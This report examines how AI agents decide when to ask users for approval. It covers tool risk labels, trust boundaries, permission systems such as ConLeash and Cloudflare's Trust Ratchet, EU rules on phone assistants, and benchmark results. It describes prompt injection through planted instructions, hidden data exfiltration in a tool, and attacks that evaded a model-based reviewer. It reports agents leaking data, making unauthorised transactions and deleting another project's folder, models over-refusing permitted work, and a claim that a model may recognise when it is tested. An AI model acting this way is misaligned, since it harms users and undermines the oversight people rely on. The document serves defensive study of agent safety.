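A tool's description can be plausible and still leave out an effect. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, give the example of a tool that writes text to a file, as described, but also sends the text's size to an outside service that collects usage statistics. They added the hidden reporting themselves, modelling it on a recent data leak in OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent. A developer who forgot about this reporting would probably label the tool as closed to the outside world. The example doesn't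 show how often such errors happen.

### One label has to cover every input

The labels describe a tool, but the harm usually comes from a particular call to it. The traveller's mail tool gets the same labels whether it sends a packing list to the traveller or the whole calendar to a stranger. Adam and colleagues make the same point about files. Writing to a test file in the project folder is harmless, but the same tool could change the settings file that a computer runs whenever someone opens a command window.

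The extreme case is a tool that runs any command the model writes. It can list the files in a folder, erase them or upload them, so the only safe option is to label it as both destructive and able to reach outside. If the client then asks before every call, the user will mostly be approving harmless commands.

Splitting tools into smaller ones helps the client tell actions apart. OpenAI recommends separate tools for listing, reading and updating projects, rather than one tool with many modes. The client can then run the listing tool without asking the user and ask before an update. OpenAI's plugin guidelines also forbid a generic tool that can run operations OpenAI hasn't had the chance to review individually.

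But splitting a mail tool can't remove the problem, because the recipient and the text are inputs. A developer could offer one tool for colleagues and another for everyone else to separate internal from external messages. To catch a mistake in the message itself, someone or something has to check the actual call, and the user needs to see what it will do before approving it.

### What counts as an open world?

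Developers who agree about what a tool does can still disagree about openWorldHint. Outreach, which makes sales software, sets it to true on every tool it offers. Outreach's *Tool Annotations* explains that all of them reach the company's own servers, so none works in a closed local environment. StackOne, which builds connections to other companies' software, also sets it to true on every tool because its tools call outside providers.

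OpenAI takes the other view. Its guidelines state that "connectivity alone does not determine this value", and a tool for a private account can count as closed even if the account is on someone else's servers. OpenAI seems to have changed its position, or at least clarified it. The earlier version required the label on tools that interact with "external systems, accounts, public platforms", which would be a natural reason to do what Outreach does.

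Both readings are sensible. Under Outreach's, the label shows that data will leave the user's computer, which matters if the user doesn't want Outreach to have it. Under OpenAI's, it shows whether the tool can reach people and places beyond a known account. OpenAI's reading is probably more informative for a user who already keeps their sales records with Outreach. If every tool has the same label, the client can't use it to tell a lookup in those records from a message to a stranger.

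The protocol's maintainers acknowledge that "external" can mean anything beyond a company's network or anything beyond one machine, depending on where the server runs. A client that connects to several servers therefore can't give openWorldHint a single meaning. If it asks for approval whenever the label is true, it will interrupt the user for every Outreach lookup. If it relaxes the rule, it may let a server whose author used the label more selectively post publicly without approval.

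Platforms disagree in similar ways about destructiveHint. StackOne automatically sets it to true only for actions that delete something, unless the developer overrides it. An action that sends an email, if declared as an ordinary write, would therefore be marked non-destructive. OpenAI would require the same action to be marked destructive.

### Proposals for better labels

Even a correct openWorldHint combines the risk that a tool sends the user's data out with the risk that it brings in a stranger's text, possibly containing planted instructions. Searching the web carries both risks. Posting to a public site mostly sends data out, while downloading a fixed news page mostly brings text in.

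Dumbris describes three labels under discussion that would separate some of these risks. egressHint would mark tools that can send data out of the system, such as by email or upload. sensitiveHint would mark tools that return private data, and reversibleHint would indicate whether the user can undo a tool's effects. Together with readOnlyHint, these labels would come much closer to the distinctions in this section. Dumbris expected sensitiveHint and egressHint to be added in a future revision, but the July 2026 changes included neither.

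The maintainers' list from March 2026 has five formal proposals, including a draft on trust and sensitivity by people at GitHub and OpenAI, and separate suggestions for labels called unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint. Part of the motivation is that a tool's risk depends on the other tools in the same session. The programmer Simon Willison calls the most dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The traveller's assistant has all three once it can read the calendar, open the conference website and send email, but a label on the calendar tool alone can't show that.

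The trust and sensitivity draft would label results as well as tools. According to Dumbris, the sensitivity level could only rise during a session, so once the assistant had read the traveller's private calendar, the client could be stricter about everything that followed.

More labels would also give authors more to get wrong. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early version of one proposal because it wasn't clear how a client would behave differently with it. The maintainers now suggest asking this about every new label, as well as whether the label's usefulness depends on it being true. If it does, they think the guarantee belongs in something that can enforce it, such as access controls or a sandbox. By that test, egressHint could help a client decide when to ask for consent, but a user who needs certainty that a tool won't send data out should block its network access.

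An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business, Cloudflare and Anthropic is working through these proposals, though it can only make recommendations. The number of proposals had grown to six by the time the Model Context Protocol published the group's charter. One of its open questions is whether a tool's labels should be able to change between calls, which might help when the tool's risk depends on its inputs.

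### Working out effects from the code

Adam and colleagues try to avoid relying on the tool author's word. Their software analyses a tool's code before anyone uses it and lists every effect the code could have, such as writing a file or sending data over the network. In the file-writing example, this list exposes the hidden statistics. The client can then refuse the tool when the user is working on confidential code and allow it otherwise.

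Analyzing a tool before it runs can't determine which file a future call will name, so the analysis must treat the tool as able to write anywhere. The researchers therefore add small sandboxes inside the tool, each wrapped around a single effect. When a call arrives, the sandbox compares the actual file or network address with the rules for that call. The analysis also confirms that every effect is inside a sandbox.

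Tests of the combination covered three programming scenarios, each with a harmless and a harmful version. In one, an agent publishes a project to GitHub, and the harmful version includes a file with a secret key. A fixed sandbox around the whole server got three of the six cases right. Analysis alone blocked all three harmful versions but also one harmless one. The combination got all six right.

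The researchers tested the method on six cases that they chose themselves, so the test is only a demonstration. It also assumed that correct rules for each call already existed. To use the method, developers have to rewrite their tools to use the sandboxes, and a remote server has to prove that it's running the analysed code. Still, effects taken from code are a better starting point than labels that a tool's author fills in by hand, at least where the code is available.

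The method has the most trouble telling actions that change something apart from actions that reach outside. Reading a post on a social media site and publishing one can both send a request to the same web domain, and the prototype filters web access by domain. It can establish that a tool reaches outside, but not what the request changes, because that depends on code running on another company's servers.

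## When does an action cross a trust boundary?

A trust boundary separates systems whose behaviour the user or platform controls from those whose behaviour neither controls. In the business trip example, the traveller's calendar is on one side and the client's mailbox is on the other. The assistant sends data across the boundary when it emails the client, and planted instructions can come in when it opens the conference website. The assistant can also hand over authority, for instance by asking a travel company's agent to rebook the trip and letting it charge the traveller's card.

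Developers who set the openWorldHint label disagree about where "outside" begins, and the phrase "platform trust boundary" has no agreed definition. Each company sets the boundary around what it controls or has decided to trust, so the same action can cross one product's boundary and stay within another's. The table gives examples for five places where designers set it.

| Boundary | Data going out | Instructions coming in | Authority handed over |
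|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of a sandbox | A file sent to an outside address | A web page downloaded into the sandbox | A command that runs without the sandbox's limits |
| List of trusted repositories and services | Code uploaded to an unlisted repository | Code copied from an unlisted project | A password given to an unlisted service |
| User's account | An email to someone else | An email from someone else | Another app connected to the account |
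| Company network | Accounts sent to a supplier | A note in a supplier's invoice | A task passed to another company's agent |
| Phone's operating system | Screen contents read by another company's assistant | That assistant's request to operate an app | Permission to act in the user's apps |

### Where products draw the line

The edge of a sandbox is the easiest boundary to enforce because the operating system enforces it. If it blocks a command from a coding agent such as Codex, the harness can ask the user whether to allow it. But a sandbox restricts access by file and network address, which reveal little about who will see the data. For example, an agent that is allowed to connect to the code-hosting site GitHub can reach both the user's private projects and everyone's public ones at the same address.

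Claude Code's auto mode defines the trust boundary with a list. An automated reviewer, itself a language model, reads a description of what Anthropic calls the user's "environment", where users can name the web domains, cloud storage, code-hosting organisations and internal services that count as inside the boundary. By default, the reviewer trusts only the repository (a project's files and their history) that Claude is working in. The employer's servers count as external until someone adds them to the list.

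The list lets the reviewer tell two projects on the same site apart. The default rules block Claude from crossing a trust boundary by running code copied from outside repositories, searching stored credentials for ones that work, or sending data to a service the user never named. A separate check scans web pages, files and command output for planted instructions before Claude reads them, and adds a warning if it finds any.

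Claude can also pass part of a task to another agent (a subagent). The subagent receives Claude's instruction as if it came from the user, so a step that was Claude's own idea would look like the user's request. The reviewer therefore checks the instruction before the subagent starts. It checks again when the subagent finishes, in case something the subagent read took control of it. If it finds a problem then, it only attaches a warning to the results.

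A trust boundary around the user's account works well for a personal assistant, and OpenAI uses this boundary when it lets plugin developers label a tool for a private account as closed. It works less well for an agent that several people share. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, gives the example of a team agent that works for Alice, who may see revenue data, and Bob, who may not. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can read, and then Bob asks it a question. Answering from the summary would leak the data to Bob, even though nothing leaves the company. The agent could use only what both may see, but it would then be less useful to Alice.

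According to Silverlock, no one can build a complete solution to this today. It cites CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office work that found privacy-violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%.

Using the company network as the boundary has the same weakness, since Alice and Bob are both inside it. Silverlock writes that security teams have spent twelve years moving away from trusting the network, following Google's BeyondCorp design, which checks the user's identity and the state of their device for each request. Network limits are still useful for agents, because they can block a connection to an outside address even if a fault in the harness lets the request through.

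### The same upload to a private or public repository

A developer who finishes a change usually "pushes" it, which means uploading it to a repository that colleagues can see. This is routine if the repository is private to the team, but the same command can publish the company's code if the repository is public. A rule that allows every push would permit that leak, and requiring approval for every push would interrupt the developer many times a day. The developer also may not be able to tell from the command where the code is going, because the destination is often given as a short nickname such as "origin".

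Anthropic's automated reviewer checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted before an agent pushes code or opens a pull request, which proposes a change to a project. The reviewer also has separate rules for where secrets, such as passwords, and other confidential information may go. Anthropic added these rules and gave the reviewer information about repositories after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted simulated attacks into records of real coding work and found that the reviewer missed some of them.

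An agent can choose a bad destination for data while trying to be helpful. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent trying to share a script for debugging wrote a command to post it on GitHub Gist, a site for sharing code. Auto mode would block the command because the user may have considered the script confidential, though it might have been safe to share with a colleague.

In auto mode, Anthropic's reviewer is supposed never to approve sending the user's code or secrets somewhere external, even if the user consents in the chat. A user who wants to make such a transfer has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can also add their own prohibitions. This is stricter than a consent gate, but the reviewer is a language model and can fail to recognise a prohibited transfer.

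Access to a destination can also change after the check, which covers only who can see the code when the upload runs. The owner of a private repository can later make it public or invite a contractor to join it.

### How ConLeash turns a yes into a boundary

Ordinary permission buttons don't distinguish between destinations. A user who clicks "always allow" for an email tool lets it send any file to anyone. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) presents ConLeash, a program that sits between an agent and its Model Context Protocol tools and is designed to give permissions a narrower scope.

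When the agent makes a tool call, ConLeash holds it and describes it in four parts:

(s, d, t, E)

Here s is where the data comes from, d is where it goes, t is whether the data is sensitive, and E is the set of effects, such as reading, writing, deleting or running a program. A language model fills in the four parts from the tool's description and the call's inputs. If the traveller's assistant searches the trip folder for an itinerary, the source is the folder, the destination is the assistant's working context, the data isn't sensitive, and the only effect is reading.

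ConLeash then compares the call with the permissions the user has already given. If ⊑ means "falls within", a call is inside a permission when all four parts are:

(s, d, t, E) ⊑ (s′, d′, t′, E′) exactly when s ⊑ s′, d ⊑ d′, t ⊑ t′ and E ⊑ E′

Permission to access the whole computer covers every folder on it, and permission to access a folder covers every file inside. Permission to read and write covers reading, and permission to use the public internet covers addresses on the internal network. These categories are broad. "Public internet" would include both the client and a stranger, so a permission can also name a particular folder or recipient.

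ConLeash lets a call run without asking the user if an existing permission covers it. If the call breaks a prohibition that the user has set, such as "never send files outside this folder to external recipients", ConLeash blocks it regardless of what else the user has allowed. It asks the user about any other call, and also when the most specific rules that cover a call disagree.

ConLeash's permission prompt offers several scopes. For the itinerary search, these might be the file, the trip folder and the folder above it. If the traveller picks the trip folder, later searches there run without another prompt. Searching the traveller's whole home directory for a passport scan falls outside that permission, so ConLeash prompts the traveller again.

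ConLeash also tracks sensitive data as it moves. If the assistant compresses the passport scan and tries to email the archive, the archive inherits the scan's "sensitive" mark. The traveller's prohibition would still stop the email, even though the file now has a different name and format. When the assistant runs a program whose effects ConLeash can't predict, ConLeash marks the output as sensitive to be safe.

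The comparison uses fixed logic, so the same four parts and the same permissions always produce the same answer. But the language model can fill in the parts wrongly. If it describes the second of two similar calls more strictly than the first, the user gets an unnecessary question.

### How well did ConLeash work?

Li and colleagues first tested ConLeash on ConsentBench, a set of 984 simulated tasks with 3,538 tool calls. They based the tasks on 13 real servers, had a language model write them, and reviewed them by hand. In 203 tasks the agent stayed within its permissions, in 640 it went beyond them, and in 141 it broke a prohibition. ConLeash made the right decision on 98.2% of calls. It let through 98.3% of the harmless ones and caught 99.4% of those it should have stopped or asked about.

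Small error rates add up over a long task. ConLeash decided every call correctly in 82.6% of tasks that used tools from several servers. It did worst on prohibitions in these tasks, with every call right in 73.9%. It couldn't enforce "never add external attendees to calendar events", for example, because its rules can't express which email domains are internal. In the user study, "only send emails to @acme.com addresses" worked, perhaps because it names the domain. A traveller who wants to be asked before the assistant contacts anyone outside the company would therefore need to specify which addresses are internal.

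The second test covered 1,435 tool calls from 50 real work sessions by six developers at two companies. Li and colleagues counted 291 boundary crossings. ConLeash caught 278 of them (95.5%), Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and "Always allow" caught none. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. ConLeash flagged the deletion because the user's permission covered only the first project, while auto mode allowed it as an ordinary file operation.

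This comparison favours ConLeash, because Li and colleagues identified the crossings using ConLeash's own definition. They acknowledge that auto mode looks for dangerous actions and doesn't track the scope of earlier approvals. The 95.5% shows that ConLeash can apply its definition to real work, but not that the developers would have wanted to hear about all 291 crossings, about one call in five, or six per session.

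In a small study, 16 people completed short tasks using both ConLeash and ordinary permission buttons. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with the ordinary buttons. With ConLeash, 41.9% of tool calls ran without a question because an earlier permission covered them. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash and one had no preference. These results are encouraging because the lasting permissions had limits, but the sample was small and some participants came through university mailing lists.

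Speed is a practical obstacle. Li and colleagues report a decision time of 8.2 milliseconds, but this excludes the 4.69 seconds the language model needs to describe each call. They expect that preparing and storing the descriptions in advance would remove most of the delay. ConLeash also assumes the servers are honest, so it doesn't protect against a tool that secretly does more than it claims.

### Permissions that only shrink

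ConLeash can gradually let an agent do more based on the user's answers. Cloudflare's Agent Access Model can only reduce a task's permissions as it runs, based on what the task has already accessed. Silverlock calls this mechanism the Trust Ratchet.

Before a task starts, a policy limits which data the agent may read, which tools it may use, and for how long. These permissions can't exceed the authority of the person or system that starts the task. The policy also lists events that trigger restrictions, such as reading a protected record. When the agent requests that record, the harness holds back the response and removes the abilities specified in the policy. It releases the data to the model only after the harness and network controls have confirmed the change.

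Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a company's accounts every night. It downloads a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers, and posts a summary to the finance team. It can also open a support case with the processor if something goes wrong. Because the report is protected, the harness removes the agent's access to the processor and the support tool before the agent can read it. One of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. When the agent tries to follow the instruction, the harness blocks it. Network controls also block the agent if it tries to connect to the processor directly.

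The summary could still leak the data, so the agent can include only a status and some totals, in a fixed format with no space for other text, and can post it only to a fixed channel.

The user's consent has a smaller role here than in ConLeash. A person can approve a new type of task, or a high-risk action that the task is still allowed to take, but can't restore an ability that the ratchet has removed. Anyone who needs that ability has to start a new task. Protected data can move to the new task only if that task starts with suitable restrictions, or if someone with authority has declassified the data.

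For the business trip, this could mean that once the assistant has read the traveller's private calendar, it loses web search and can email only the client. A hidden instruction to forward the calendar to a stranger would then fail, even if the address looked plausible. But the assistant also couldn't copy in a colleague if the client replied asking it to, even with the traveller's approval. It would also need to look up the conference programme before opening the calendar.

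Silverlock accepts that broad restrictions will also block harmless actions, and proposes using records of refusals to improve the policy for later tasks. It offers a reference design and a worked example but no measurements, so it's unclear how often real tasks would get stuck. The design seems best suited to repetitive jobs such as the nightly accounts, where someone can list the necessary outputs in advance, and less suited to a personal assistant, whose tasks are harder to predict.

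### Rival assistants on Android phones and iPhones

On a phone, the user and the platform owner may disagree about which software is inside the trust boundary. A user who installs another company's assistant on an Android phone may trust it as much as Google's Gemini. To Google, it's outside software that needs permission to read the screen and operate other apps. Google competes with that assistant and also controls the operating system, so it can require the user's consent or refuse access altogether.

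The European Union's Digital Markets Act limits how large platforms can use this power. Its Article 6(7) requires them to give rivals free and effective access to the features their own services use. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* page explains a decision of July 16, 2026 that applies this rule to 11 Android features. The features include sending messages through the user's apps and "screen automation", in which an assistant operates an app in a separate window by imitating the user. Google must provide nearly all of this access in the next major version of Android, no later than August 1, 2027.

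On competition, the Commission argues that Gemini already has these abilities and that a rival without them can't offer a comparable assistant. Consent prompts can also put a rival at a disadvantage. If Android asked users to approve every step a rival took but let Gemini work uninterrupted, many people would soon switch to Gemini. Under the decision, users will always be able to consent explicitly to an assistant's access, but additional friction for rivals is forbidden. Rivals must have the same consent conditions as Google for access to the microphone, camera and screen.

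The security argument is that an assistant with this access can read private messages and act in the user's name. Google's competition director, Oliver Bethell, said the decision would "weaken vital security protections on Android", according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*. Asking for consent doesn't enable users to judge an assistant's security. As Bologa (2026) points out in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI*, a user may understand why an assistant needs to hear a conversation and still be unable to tell whether it will keep the recording secure.

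The Commission lets Google require certification for five of the most sensitive features, including screen automation. Google or independent certifiers would check a rival's privacy and security, and Google's own services must meet the same conditions. Users can waive certification for a particular assistant, but Google warns that scammers could exploit this.

Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, objects that these five features are also among the most valuable to a competitor. Google will approve the other certifiers and can suspend an assistant that it believes is causing serious harm. Some conditions, such as being "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", are also hard to test. In an earlier decision about Apple, the Commission said that a platform can't exclude others merely because it doesn't trust them. It also said that Article 6(7) allows exceptions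 to protect the system's integrity, but not for security in general.

A rival assistant gives another company access to the user's data, which is a good reason to ask the user before connecting it and to check its security. But Gemini can also misread a task or follow a planted instruction, so a consent requirement for sending messages or making purchases should apply equally to both assistants.

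Apple has kept its new assistant, Siri AI, off iPhones and iPads in the EU. In a June 2026 statement, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, Apple blames regulators for rejecting its proposals to support other assistants safely. According to Clubic's *Siri AI bloquée dans l'UE sur iPhone, la Commission européenne s'explique*, one proposal was to gradually introduce, over 18 months, an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent that would give rivals access to the same functions as Siri AI. Apple argues that the European Commission's reading of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) would let any AI system into users' messages, files and apps without the necessary safeguards.

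Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier gave a different account, saying that Apple had asked for an exemption of at least 18 months instead of finding a way to comply, according to PYMNTS's *EU Rejects Apple’s Claims Over Siri AI Delay in Europe*. He said that with an exemption, other AI agents wouldn't "have an equal chance to be chosen by iPhone users", according to Geo News' *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026). Siri AI is available on Macs in the EU because the Commission hasn't designated the Mac's operating system under this part of the law.

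*EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, held a call on June 30. When Apple released test versions of iOS 27.3, it still referred to talks with Brussels but announced no agreement, according to *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet*. *Breaking the Apple-Siri EU DMA Deadlock Without Sacrificing Privacy or Security* (Das, 2026), an independent inventor's personal internet draft with no official standing, suggests that phones check each request again when it takes effect.

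Google appealed the Android decision to the EU's General Court in September. It still has to publish draft certification terms by February 1, 2027, and the European Commission expects final terms by May 1.

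## How do agents decide when to ask?

Suppose a designer wants the traveller's assistant to ask before it writes to anyone outside the company or spends money. Code in the harness can apply that decision to each step using fixed rules. The model can also apply it by following a confirmation policy, which is a set of written rules about which actions need the user's approval first. Or a second model can judge whether the user should see each proposed action. Products often combine these methods.

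### Fixed rules in the harness

A fixed rule produces the same result every time, and text planted in a web page can't change it. In one example from OpenAI's developer guide to computer use, a model creates a visitor badge. The harness lets the model read the page, type and click. Before the model types or clicks, the code checks the action and allows only typing "Mira" in the name field or clicking the "Create badge" button. In another example, the code checks a button's position again just before the click, in case the page has changed since the first check.

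These rules work because the developer knows the page in advance. On an unfamiliar airline website, the harness can't easily identify which button buys the ticket, so developers can fall back on broader rules. For example, according to OpenAI's *Computer Use*, Codex asks for permission to use each desktop app. But this kind of rule only limits which apps the agent may use, and an agent can often both view a draft and send it in the same app.

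Newer models make it harder to decide when to ask. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short programs that operate the browser, instead of requesting one click at a time. A program can contain many clicks, with loops and conditions. A harness that approves the whole program may be unable to determine in advance which clicks will happen, so the developer has to apply permission rules where the program runs.

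### Magentic-UI's action guard

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that uses fixed rules for the clear cases and a second model for the rest. The developer gives each type of action one of three labels. Uploading a file is "always irreversible", so the user has to approve it. Scrolling is "never irreversible", so it runs immediately. Clicking a button is "maybe irreversible", so the system passes the click to a judge, which is a language model with its own instructions.

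The judge sees the proposed action and the history of the task. It applies two tests: whether the action is irreversible, and whether it is potentially harmful or impactful. Its instructions spell these out as four questions:

- Could the action have real consequences for the user's safety or security?
- Could it cause changes that are irreversible or complicated to undo?
- Does it affect the integrity of data, privacy or the state of an important system?
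- Could it affect other users or outside parties in any impactful way?

If the answer to any of these questions is yes, the user must approve the action. The judge should also require approval when it is unsure. The instructions' examples of actions that need approval include submitting a form, sending an email, making a purchase and typing sensitive information. A search query that isn't sensitive can go ahead without approval. The judge should therefore allow a search for the traveller's conference but require approval for one that combines the traveller's name with the name of a clinic, because that search could disclose private information even though it changes nothing.

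The judge decides only whether to involve the user, whereas Codex's Auto-review and Claude Code's auto mode can settle the matter without the user.

Mozannar and colleagues tried 24 adversarial scenarios, such as fake browser updates and web pages with planted instructions. In 15 of them, the agent made a new plan and waited for the user to approve it. In another, the agent printed the system's settings at the user's request. These settings can include secret keys, but the sandbox contained no sensitive ones. In one scenario, the agent was instructed to open Magentic-UI's own web page and approve its plans as if it were the user, but the system blocked access to the page. These results support the combination of plan approval, sandbox and guard as a whole, but they provide little evidence of how accurate the judge is.

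In a study with 12 users, participants wanted approvals for payments, emails and subscriptions. Six thought the agent didn't need approval to add an item to a shopping cart, since this carried little risk. Two others would have accepted more approvals than were strictly necessary. Mozannar and colleagues also found no clear signal for when the agent should interrupt the user to ask for help. They settled on the wording of the agent's instruction about when to ask by trying the system informally.

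### OpenAI's two layers

OpenAI has relied mainly on training the model to ask. Operator had to ask before making purchases, sending emails or deleting calendar events, and OpenAI barred it from trading stocks. Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, asked before finalising actions that affect "the state of the world" (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025).

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) describes two layers of policy. OpenAI writes a platform policy for high-risk actions, and a developer who builds a product on the model can add a confirmation policy in the developer message, which contains the developer's instructions to the model. For example, a travel company could tell the model to ask before it changes any booking. OpenAI trains its models to prioritize system and developer instructions over the user's messages, so a user shouldn't be able to cancel the policy by typing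 "never ask me".

A written policy is easier to change than a trained habit. OpenAI can correct it quickly when a problem appears, and developers can adapt it to their products. OpenAI made such a correction before the September 2026 launch of "dots", which are agents that run continuously and take on work without waiting for a new request. Testers posing as attackers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and how they asked for confirmation, so OpenAI revised the policy and retested some of the scenarios. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the changes reduced the problems, even where the user had told a dot to work alone and never ask permission.

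A confirmation policy depends on the model recognising when to ask, so ChatGPT agent had a backup in the harness. The harness paused the agent if the user became inactive or left the conversation while the agent was browsing a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account.

### How often do OpenAI's models ask when they should?

For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI measured "confirmation recall", the share of relevant actions for which the agent correctly asked the user first. The agent scored 91.0%, close to the 90.8% and 92.1% of two versions of Operator. OpenAI considers 91.0% an underestimate because many apparent failures were scoring errors. Recall was higher for critical actions, at 100% for financial transactions and for changes to access permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes communications.

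The later cards report scores in three categories. This table combines the results for GPT-5.5 with those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July:

| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes communications | General confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
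| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The models almost always ask before the actions that matter most. Their scores for general confirmations are lower and have barely changed. If a score of 0.94 means that a model misses 6% of the necessary questions, and the misses are independent, an agent that needs to ask ten times will miss at least one question 46% of the time. Ordinary tasks may be easier than the test, though.

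OpenAI gives no matching score for unnecessary questions, although a model that asked before every click would have perfect recall.

### GPT-6 Astra with and without the policy

The test in the GPT-6 Astra card is more informative because OpenAI ran the same models with and without the confirmation policy. The agents worked in realistic applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. Every task could be completed safely, but OpenAI made the tasks deliberately adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, so the rates below don't show how often these models go wrong in ordinary use.

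| Unintended outcomes | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised external communication | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Data exfiltration | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |

Some rates are higher than the overall rate, presumably because OpenAI calculated each rate only over tasks where that outcome was possible. Data exfiltration means data went somewhere it shouldn't have.

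The policy prevented more than half of Sol's unintended outcomes. It cut unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths but unauthorised communications by only about a third. One plausible reason is that a purchase usually ends with a recognisable button, while a message can look like a normal part of the task. Two smaller models, Terra and Luna, improved about as much as Sol overall.

Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it, so training seems to have made more difference than the written rules. The policy still reduced Astra's unauthorised transactions by more than a third, but asking for confirmation evidently did little to stop it from leaking data. Its data exfiltration rose from 4.3% to 4.5%, which is too small a change to suggest that the policy made things worse, especially as OpenAI gives no margins of error. An agent may not recognise a disclosure as an action that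 needs approval, for instance when it shares a file that contains more than the recipient should see.

OpenAI doesn't report how many questions the policy added. Some of the improvement could have come from interrupting users often, so the results don't show how well the models chose when to ask.

When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported that the model had 89% fewer unintended outcomes than Sol and 74.7% fewer than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on an internal benchmark for computer use. The rates in the card imply a smaller advantage over Sol, with 82% fewer unintended outcomes without the policy and 62.5% fewer with it. OpenAI ran the launch benchmark during training, so the model or the tasks may have differed.

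*OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra's lead over Sol is much smaller in these work tasks than in some of OpenAI's other tests, and suggests that Astra may recognise when it is being tested. OpenAI also lists this as a limitation of its alignment tests. If Astra behaved better because it recognised the tests, both of its rates would be too low, and the policy might matter more in ordinary use than the small overall drop suggests.

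Long-running agents are a harder case because their permissions can change as they work. OpenAI gave dots a series of related tasks in which the limits often changed without the user saying so, and the agent had to infer them from records, earlier decisions and the confirmation policy. Moderate oversteps, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI found no severe breaches. In a separate test where permissions changed explicitly, dots adapted correctly in all 17 cases.

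### Errors on DelegationBench

OpenAI's tests compare its models' behaviour with OpenAI's own expectations. Pochampally (2026), in *DelegationBench*, tested ten models from several companies on cases where the user's wishes were less clear. Each of the 156 short scenarios contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action, and the model has four choices:

- **Act:** The agent has the permission and information it needs, as when the traveller has asked it to move a particular calendar entry.
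- **Ask for permission:** The action is clear, but the user should approve it first, as with buying a non-refundable ticket.
- **Ask for information:** A necessary fact is missing, such as which of two clients named Maria should get the email.
- **Refuse:** The agent shouldn't do it for some other reason, for instance because it would cause harm.

Many tests combine questions about permission with questions about timing, but the two call for different answers. When Pochampally replied to agents' questions with a plain "yes", the agent went ahead in 97.5% of cases where it had simply asked for permission, but in only 33.3% of cases where it had asked about timing, because "yes" doesn't answer a question about when to act.

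Three computer science students labelled the scenarios independently. At least two agreed on 149 of them, but all three agreed on only 79. Their labels are therefore a rough guide to what a user might want, and the right moment to ask depends partly on personal preference. Nearly all the majority labels were "act" or "ask for permission", so the benchmark shows little about when models should refuse or request information.

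The table gives each model's agreement with the majority and its two kinds of error, in percent:

| Model | Agreed on all four choices | Acted when the majority wouldn't | Held back when the majority would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4 | 20.2 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9 | 25.3 | 23.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7 | 36.5 | 20.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5 | 40.3 | 20.9 |
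| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4 | 43.8 | 22.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0 | 41.5 | 22.3 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7 | 38.5 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1 | 54.8 | 19.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5 | 55.3 | 23.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6 | 58.8 | 25.8 |

All ten models held back unnecessarily at broadly similar rates, but they differed much more in how often they acted too soon. GPT-5.6 Sol acted too soon in more than half of the cases where the students would have stopped.

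On other benchmarks, models are often too cautious. Pochampally cites SteerBench-Work, where models wrongly held up authorised work far more often than they wrongly allowed unsafe work, and AgentBoundary, where models often refused permitted actions that only looked risky. So whether models ask too much or too little depends heavily on which cases a researcher chooses.

A high score also doesn't show that a model understands why it should ask. To demonstrate this, Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for certain risk words and phrases about missing information. The rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models did, though he wrote it after seeing the benchmark.

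The benchmark's 48 matched pairs are a better test of this. Each pair changes one feature of a scenario, such as whether the agent moves a thumbnail image to the Trash or deletes it permanently. The keyword rule's decision changed in only 9 pairs, while the models responded as intended in 45.8% to 70.8% of the 48.

The models reacted most strongly to whether the user had asked for the action. When the instruction no longer requested it, they acted 78.3 to 100 percentage points less often. A majority of the students, however, would still have acted in 8 of 12 such cases. Making an action irreversible also made every model more cautious, by 16.7 to 63.3 points.

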